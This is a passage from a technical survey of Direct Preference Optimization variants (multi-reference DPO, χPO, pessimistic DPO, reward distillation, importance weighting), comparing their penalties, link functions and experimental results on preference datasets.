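| 0.1 | 19.58 | 10.99 | Degenerate text | 10.31 |
| 0.01 | 17.18 | 15.37 | Degenerate text | 9.16 |
| 0.005 | 15.34 | 11.70 | Degenerate text | 3.29 |
| Best with itself as reference | 16.25 | 16.25 | 10.46 | 10.46 |

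Mistral-7B improved by 4 points over its best earlier score with the related Mistral reference, but got slightly worse with the much stronger Llama-3 reference. Tulu-2-7B improved only with the Llama-3 reference. With the Mistral reference, it scored below the 8.50 it had before any preference training.

Liu and colleagues conclude that a stronger reference helps only if it is similar enough to the model being trained, perhaps through a shared architecture or training corpus. Their evidence is mostly the one large gain. Tulu-2-7B comes from Llama 2, so it is less closely related to Llama-3-70B, and its gain of 0.7 points is smaller than the benchmark's standard error of about 1.1. The two models also use different tokenizers, but DPO can still use them together because it needs only the log-probability of each whole response.

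The best β was 1.0 for both successful combinations, compared with 0.01 or 0.02 when the model was its own reference. At β = 1.0, a fitted preference of 0.95 requires the policy's log-odds of y_w over y_l to exceed the reference's by only 2.9 nats. The loss therefore mostly trains the policy to match the stronger model's preferences on each pair, which is close to distillation. A large β is useful here because the reference is worth imitating, but it may also keep the policy from getting much better than the reference. Mistral-7B scored 20.25, just below the reference's own 20.55.

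A mismatched reference can cause trouble from the first step, because the margin h no longer starts at zero. Suppose the initial policy's log-odds for a preference pair are 100 nats below those of the reference. At β = 0.1, the pair starts with a weight of almost 1, and the policy's log-odds must rise by 129 nats to reach a fitted preference of 0.95, instead of the usual 29. If such gaps reflect differences in how the two models phrase responses more than the quality of the responses, much of the training goes into closing them.

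### Several references at once

Developers who can't tell which reference is best might use several. Le, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Reference Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, replace the KL penalty with a weighted sum of penalties, one for each reference:

$$\max_\pi\;\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\sum_{k}\alpha_k\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{k}\big),\qquad \sum_k\alpha_k=1$$

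They considered an exact solution too difficult and optimised a lower bound instead. The bound leads to the ordinary DPO loss with a "virtual" reference, the weighted harmonic mean of the individual ones:

$$\tilde\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)=\left(\sum_k\frac{\alpha_k}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{k}(y|x)}\right)^{-1}$$

*Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) later derived the exact solution, which has the same form but with a geometric mean in place of the harmonic one. The weighted sum of the penalties depends on the references only through the weighted average of their log-probabilities, which is the logarithm of a geometric mean. The sum therefore equals a single KL divergence from the normalised geometric mean, plus a constant.

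The choice of mean makes a large difference for long responses. Suppose two references with equal weights assign log-probabilities of −200 and −250 to a response. The geometric mean gives a log-probability of −225 before normalisation, while the harmonic mean gives −249.3, close to the lower of the two. Reducing the second model's weight from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the harmonic mean's value only to −247.7. The harmonic mean therefore depends mostly on whichever model assigns the response the lowest probability, and very little on the weights.

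Le and colleagues report that models from different families can assign the same text log-probabilities that differ by hundreds of nats, enough to make the loss explode. They therefore limit how far the other references can be from the first, which is also the policy's starting point. If the first reference gives a response log-probability ℓ, they clip the others to the range between (1 + ε)ℓ and (1 − ε)ℓ. With ℓ = −200 and ε = 0.05, the range is −210 to −190, so a log-probability of −300 becomes −210. Each response in a pair has its own ε. The two values add up to a chosen ε_max, and the response with the lower log-probability gets the larger ε.

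They tested the rule on a small dataset, with Llama-2-7B as the first reference. The second was either another fine-tuned Llama or a Mistral model. The figures are the accuracy of the implicit reward on held-out pairs, averaged over five runs:

| ε_max | Llama with Llama | Llama with Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary DPO) | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
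| No clipping | 0.51 | 0.45 |

The unrelated reference helped more than the related one with the right amount of clipping, but did more harm without clipping. Liu and colleagues didn't use clipping, which may also help explain their poor results with mismatched references. On three larger datasets, adding Mistral as a reference raised Llama's accuracy by 3 to 5 points over DPO, but adding Llama as a reference raised Mistral's by about a point at most. With three references, average scores on six knowledge and reasoning benchmarks were 1.0 to 1.3 points above DPO's.

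A later test was much less favourable. In *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs*, Wu and Echarghaoui (2025) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with seven references of up to 14 billion parameters. On UltraFeedback, Le and colleagues' method produced numerical errors within five batches, even with a lower learning rate and gradient clipping. Wu and Echarghaoui suspect that the dataset's long responses caused the errors. They then tried four better ways to set the weights, but ordinary DPO with any one of six of the seven references beat every multi-reference method on a safety dataset and all but one of those methods on UltraFeedback.

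They also criticise Le and colleagues' weights for using the same labelled pair that the loss is about to train on. This objection is only partly right, because the weights depend on the absolute difference between a reference's log-probabilities for the two responses. Swapping the labels doesn't change that difference, so the weights contain no information about which response won.

From these results, Wu and Echarghaoui conclude that the choice of reference matters little, and that the reference serves to check grammatical coherence while the preference pairs provide almost all of the training signal. But they trained on 5,000 examples and measured only how well the trained models ranked held-out pairs. Liu and colleagues judged generated text and found that the choice mattered a great deal. At β = 0.1, Tulu-2-7B produced usable answers with one strong reference and degenerate text with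 the other.

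## Penalties that constrain more than the DPO loss does

Hybrid Preference Optimization adds a reverse KL penalty to the DPO loss, which should help if DPO's problem is too little KL regularisation. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that KL is the wrong penalty. In the earlier example of a policy that puts 1% of its probability on a response it has made e²⁰⁰ times as likely, the KL penalty at β = 0.1 is only 0.2 units of reward.

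### How reward errors carry over to a new policy

Suppose the training responses come from the reference policy. Let e(y) be the learned reward's error on response y, and let ε² be the average of e² over the reference's responses. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits the average error on another policy's responses:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|e|=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\,|e|\right]\le\varepsilon\sqrt{C_\pi},\qquad C_\pi=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right]$$

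The coverage coefficient C_π is the average probability ratio over the policy's own responses, whereas the earlier coverage constant was the largest ratio. C_π equals 1 when the policy matches the reference and is about 10⁸⁵ for the policy with the 1% habit.

The chi-squared divergence is the same quantity on a different scale:

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}-1\right)^2\right]=\frac{C_\pi-1}{2}$$

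A penalty of βC_π therefore grows faster than the error it guards against. The error minus the penalty, ε√C_π − βC_π, is at most ε²/(4β), so no policy can gain more than that by exploiting errors in the reward.

The KL penalty sets no such limit. In the earlier example, a rare response with a reference probability of 10⁻⁸ is overrated by 3 units. At β = 0.1, a policy that gives this response almost every time has a KL penalty of only 1.8 units. C_π is about 10⁸ for that policy, so the chi-squared penalty would be millions of units.

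Huang and colleagues describe this as pessimism, the principle from offline reinforcement learning that a learner should assume the lowest reward the data allow when the data leave the reward uncertain.

### The changed link function

Their method, χ²-Preference Optimization (χPO), starts from an objective with both penalties:

$$\max_\pi\;\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

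The KL term keeps the DPO derivation valid. With the chi-squared penalty alone, the optimal policy gives some responses a probability of exactly zero, so their rewards can't be recovered from it. The KL term keeps every probability positive. Any positive weight on it is enough, and the theoretical guarantee stays the same.

Let z be the ratio π/π_ref for a response. Solving the objective gives r = β(z + log z) plus a constant for each prompt, where DPO has r = β log z. The loss is then

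$$-\log\sigma\Big(\mathrm{clip}\big[\beta\phi(z_w)-\beta\phi(z_l)\big]\Big),\qquad \phi(z)=z+\log z$$

The clipping keeps the bracket between −2R and 2R, where R is the largest possible reward and the smallest is zero. The function φ, which converts a probability ratio into an implicit reward, is called the link function. It compares with DPO's logarithm as follows:

| Ratio z | DPO link, log z | χPO link, z + log z |
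|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −6.9 | −6.9 |
| 0.1 | −2.3 | −2.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 12.3 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 1,006.9 |

As a response's ratio rises from 10 to 1,000, DPO's logarithmic link triples, while χPO's link grows about 82-fold. At β = 0.1, that increase takes 0.46 units of extra reward under DPO's objective and 99 under χPO's. Below a ratio of 1, the two links are almost the same.

The optimal policy under χPO's objective can multiply a response's probability by at most 1 + R/β, compared with exp(R/β) for KL alone. With R = 5 and β = 0.1, these limits are 51 and e⁵⁰. The overrated response in the example would rise from 10⁻⁸ to only about 3 × 10⁻⁷.

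The same limit applies to responses whose high reward is accurate. An excellent response with a reference probability of e⁻⁶⁰ can become at most 51 times as likely, so in practice the policy will never produce it. The limit also keeps the optimum's KL divergence from the reference within log 51, or 3.9 nats. Drawing 51 responses from the reference and keeping the best one limits each response's probability in the same way. χPO's exact optimum is therefore conservative unless β is very small.

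### An example where no KL weight works well

A larger β also protects against overrated responses under KL, so the case for chi-squared needs an example in which tuning β is not enough. Huang and colleagues construct one with four responses. Suppose there are 100 preference pairs, sampled from a reference that gives y₁ half the time, y₂ and y₃ 0.5% each, and y₄ the remaining 49%. The true rewards are 0.5, 1, 0 and 0. In about 13% of such datasets, neither y₂ nor y₃ appears. If the learner knows only that one of the two has a reward of 1, it may pick the wrong one. When it wrongly picks y₃, the exact optima are:

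| Policy | y₁ | y₃ | True expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.26 |
| KL, β = 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| KL, best β (0.22) | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| χPO, β = 0.1 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| χPO, best β (0.07) | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.48 |

With KL at β = 0.1, training makes the policy worse than the reference. Even with the best KL weight, the policy reaches only 0.42, because a β large enough to limit the probability of y₃ also leaves too much on y₄. χPO reaches 0.48, close to the 0.5 that a policy would get by always giving y₁. Its advantage grows with more data. Huang and colleagues show that χPO's shortfall in this kind of problem shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of pairs, while the KL method improves exponentially more slowly.

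The example also shows another way likelihood displacement can happen. At β = 0.1, the KL optimum lowers the probability of y₁, the better of the two responses that the data mostly compare, from 0.50 to 0.40. This drop occurs because the learned reward extrapolates wrongly to a response outside the data, not because responses share tokens.

### The guarantee and its assumptions

Huang and colleagues prove that, with a well-chosen β, χPO's expected reward falls short of any comparison policy π† by at most a constant multiple of

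$$V\,e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\pi^\dagger}\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here |Π| is the number of policies the model can represent, δ is the chance that the guarantee fails, and V is an upper bound on the differences in implicit reward. Theorists call this a single-policy guarantee because only the comparison policy needs good coverage, whereas DPO needs global coverage.

The proof requires Bradley-Terry labels, responses sampled from the reference policy, and a model that can represent the exact optimum of the mixed objective. It also requires every policy in the class to have implicit reward differences no larger than V on all responses, including those outside the data. Without the Bradley-Terry assumption, preferences can be circular, and Huang and colleagues prove that no method can have a single-policy guarantee for arbitrary preferences.

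The bound is too loose to be numerically useful. C_π is at least the exponential of the reverse KL, so a comparison policy 20 nats from the reference has a coefficient of at least 485 million. With R = 5, the factor e^{2R} is about 22,000, although this factor comes from the Bradley-Terry model and also appears in earlier theory. Choosing the best β also requires knowing the coverage of the comparison policy. Without that knowledge, the bound depends on C_π instead of its square root.

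### Summarisation at low β

The experiments used a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4o judged the final checkpoint of each run against a baseline. These are average win rates over three seeds, with standard errors:

| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
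| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

At the standard setting of β = 0.05 and one epoch, the two methods are indistinguishable. χPO's advantage appears when training is longer or β is smaller, and at β = 0.005 DPO fails completely. (Huang and colleagues describe χPO as robust over two orders of magnitude of β, but the two values in these results differ by a factor of ten.)

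The link function explains most of this. If the rejected response keeps its reference probability, fitting a preference of 0.95 with DPO requires the preferred response's log-probability to rise by 59 nats at β = 0.05 and by 589 at β = 0.005. With χPO, the required increases are 4.0 and 6.4 nats, so reducing β tenfold adds only 2.4 nats.

χPO offers no such protection when the margin grows because the rejected response becomes less probable. If the preferred response stays where it is, the rejected one must fall by 58 nats at β = 0.05 and 588 at β = 0.005, almost the same as under DPO. The gradient does favour raising the preferred response, since it multiplies that part of the update by 1 + z_w and the lowering part by 1 + z_l. But if both responses lose probability, both factors approach 1 and χPO's update becomes DPO's.

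These runs don't show whether the shape of the penalty matters or only its strength. χPO's objective adds a second penalty to DPO's KL penalty, so it regularises more strongly at the same β, and its policies had much lower KL from the reference. A fairer test would compare the two at equal KL, as Rafailov and colleagues did for DPO and IPO. DPO also peaked at about half an epoch, so choosing an earlier checkpoint would have avoided some of its decline.

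### Other divergences in the DPO loss

χPO is a special case of a more general construction. An f-divergence averages f(π/π_ref) over the reference's responses, for some convex function f. Huang and colleagues' derivation uses a 2023 result by Wang, Jiang and colleagues, which gives the reward at the optimum as β f′(z) plus a constant for each prompt. The derivative f′ thus becomes the link function. (The result requires f′ to be undefined at zero, which is why chi-squared alone doesn't qualify.)

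The choice of f determines which changes saturate the loss. At β = 0.1, a fitted preference of 0.95 requires one of these changes in log-probability, in nats:

| Penalty | Link | Raise only y_w | Lower only y_l | Largest ratio at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL (DPO) | log z | 29 | 29 | exp(R/β) |
| Chi-squared plus reverse KL (χPO) | z + log z | 3.3 | 28 | 1 + R/β |
| Forward KL | −1/z | Impossible | 3.4 | No fixed limit |

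Forward KL does almost the opposite of χPO. It stops lowering the rejected response's probability after a small drop, but raising the preferred response's probability alone can increase the fitted preference to at most 0.525.

The optimum can include responses that the reference never gives only if f′ stays bounded at very large ratios. This is true of forward KL, where f′(z) = −1/z never rises above zero, but not of chi-squared or reverse KL, where f′ grows without limit.

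The loss depends only on the two stored responses whichever f is chosen, so changing f does not replace the missing comparisons. In the earlier example, the reference probabilities are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and a single pair prefers y₁ to y₂. The policies (0.792, 0.008, 0.2) and (0.0099, 0.000014, 0.99) have the same χPO loss, because the second offsets its much lower probability for y₁ by lowering y₂ further. The chi-squared penalty doesn't rule out the second policy either, because the reference produces y₃ 20% of the time, so the ratio of policy to reference probability for y₃ can't exceed 5.

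Huang and colleagues note that the 2023 work doesn't offer theoretical guidance on which divergence to prefer. The alternatives are also hard to use as written on long responses. A response whose log-probability has risen by 50 nats has a χPO link of about e⁵⁰, and one whose log-probability has fallen by 50 nats has a forward-KL link of −e⁵⁰. Without clipping or a similar measure, a single pair could dominate a batch.

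### Pessimistic DPO

Fisch and colleagues leave the DPO loss alone and add forward KL as a separate term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}+\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

The added term selects the reward function whose optimal policy has the lowest forward KL from the reference, among those whose DPO loss is within some tolerance of the minimum. The weight γ sets the tolerance.

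Of the policies with equal DPO loss in the three-response example, the one with the lowest forward KL is (0.792, 0.008, 0.2), which leaves y₃ exactly where it was. (A small reverse-KL penalty raised y₃ to 0.32.)

Forward KL also prevents infinite margins, because it becomes infinite as the policy's probability of y₂ goes to zero. Fisch and colleagues used γ from 0.0001 to 0.01. With a unanimous label and β = 0.1, the best margin in this example is 78 nats at the low end of that range and 32 nats at the high end. Reverse KL approaches a finite limit as the probability of y₂ goes to zero, so adding a small amount of it leaves the best margin infinite.

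Forward KL barely penalises responses that are rare under the reference. A policy that puts 1% of its probability on responses the reference almost never gives, and otherwise matches the reference, has a forward KL of only about 0.01 nats. Pessimistic DPO therefore preserves the reference's usual responses but does little to prevent occasional strange ones.

Huang and colleagues also object to the theory behind Fisch and colleagues' method. Fisch and colleagues start from an objective that maximises a policy's worst-case improvement over the reference across a set of plausible rewards, minus the usual KL penalty. Their proof swaps the order of maximising over policies and minimising over rewards, which requires the set of rewards to be convex, meaning it contains every mixture of its members.

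The theorem can fail when the set of rewards isn't convex. Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equally often, and the set contains two rewards, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Any move towards one response loses under the other reward, so the best pessimistic policy is the reference itself, but the theorem gives the optimum for one of the two rewards. This problem doesn't arise if each response's probability can be set freely, because the rewards that nearly minimise the DPO loss then form a convex set, but a neural network's set of rewards generally isn't convex.

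Huang and colleagues prove that the added term can fail in a version of their four-response problem. The reference gives y₂ and y₃ equal probability, so forward KL is the same for the right policy and the wrong one. Their proof allows the model only those two policies. A more flexible model could keep both rare responses near their reference probabilities, which would lower the forward KL.

### Reward distillation

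Fisch and colleagues got better results by changing the target of training. Their method first fits an ordinary reward model to the preference pairs and scores the stored responses once. It then trains the policy so that its implicit reward matches the differences between those scores:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{distill}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)-\beta h\big)^2\Big]$$

In distillation, a score gap of 2 at β = 0.1 gives a target margin of 20 nats, and the loss rises again if the margin exceeds that target. IPO corresponds to a gap of 1 for every pair, whereas distillation sets a larger target when one response is clearly better than when it is only slightly better.

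The reward model's targets are always finite, but when labels are unanimous, they stay moderate only if developers regularise the reward model or stop training it in time. The reward model can be larger than the policy. It can also score responses that no annotator has seen, which would supply some of the missing comparisons, but only as accurately as the reward model generalises.

The main experiment tested what happens when preference data have a misleading bias towards length. Fisch and colleagues trained an oracle reward model on human comparisons of Reddit summaries and used it to relabel the data. The oracle preferred the longer summary in 61% of pairs where the lengths clearly differed. They selected training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time, and measured how much each method raised the oracle's average score. They tuned every method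 on validation data, trying seven values of β for the DPO variants and seven settings for IPO.

When longer summaries won half the time or less, every method that used distillation beat both DPO and IPO (p < 0.01). An ensemble of five reward models, each trained on a subset with a different length bias, generally did best in this range. When longer summaries won more than 60% of the time, distillation from a single reward model did best and again significantly beat DPO and IPO. Pessimistic DPO without distillation reduced likelihood displacement and the growth in KL but showed no benefit over the distilled versions, so staying closer to the reference was not enough to match their rewards.

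The ensemble's designers knew which bias to vary, an advantage that real projects may lack. During training, the policy often matched the reward model whose bias was opposite to that of the policy's own data. An ensemble made from different checkpoints of one reward model gave no gain. Distillation from a single model is a fairer comparison with DPO, since it uses the same pairs and no knowledge of the bias.

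Gains over DPO were small on data without an artificial bias. On Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, with Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge, win rates against the starting model were 65.8% for the ensemble, 65.6% for single-model distillation and 64.2% for DPO. In direct comparisons with DPO, the ensemble won 49.7% and lost 46.9%, while single-model distillation won 48.2% and lost 48.2%.

### Reweighting the stored responses

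Importance weights try to make an offline loss behave as if its responses came from the current policy. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) starts from the mismatch that Tang and colleagues identified, in which the loss penalises squared margins on stored pairs instead of on the policy's own responses. The proposed correction multiplies the objective by each response's sequence-level ratio:

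$$w(y)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}=\prod_t\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t|x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t|x,y_{<t})}$$

The accompanying theorem states that, with these weights, minimising the squared penalty also minimises the KL divergence. The policy doesn't have to generate new responses during training, and DPO already computes both probabilities.

Because the ratio is a product over tokens, it varies enormously. If each of 200 tokens becomes 5% more probable, the weight is about 17,000. If each becomes 5% less probable, it is about 0.00004. The method clips the weights, which reduces their variance but biases the estimate. With a cap of 10, for example, a response with a ratio of 1,000 gets only a hundredth of its correct weight.

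The weights can slow likelihood displacement. When both responses in a pair have become rare under the policy, their weights are close to zero and the pair has little further effect. But the pair then can't reverse the displacement either, and weighting can't make up for responses missing from the data. The formula also assumes that the stored responses came from the reference policy, which is often untrue of public datasets.

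### What each method constrains

The methods differ most in which responses they use to measure movement:

| Method | What it constrains | Responses it needs | Extra cost over DPO | Finite margin for unanimous labels? | Settles uncompared responses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| χPO | Large rises in a stored response's probability | Stored pairs | Almost none | Only through clipping | No |
| Pessimistic DPO | Forward KL | Stored pairs and samples from the reference | Generating the samples, once if stored | Yes | Yes, in favour of the reference's proportions |
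| Reward distillation | The margin on each scored pair | Stored pairs, plus any others the reward model scores | Training and running a reward model | Yes | Only those it scores |
| Importance weighting | Margins on responses the policy still gives | Stored pairs | Almost none | Not with DPO's logistic loss | No |
| Hybrid Preference Optimization | Reverse KL | Stored pairs and fresh samples from the policy | Generating throughout training | Not at the small weights tested | Yes, in favour of staying near the reference |

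Clipping in χPO only partly solves the problem of unanimous labels. Once the clipped difference reaches 2R, the loss is flat, so it stops pushing the margin up but doesn't penalise larger margins. The "yes" entries for uncompared responses assume that each response's probability can be set independently and that there are enough samples to measure the penalty. In a language model, samples from the reference are less likely to be enough, because they rarely include the responses that have gained probability.
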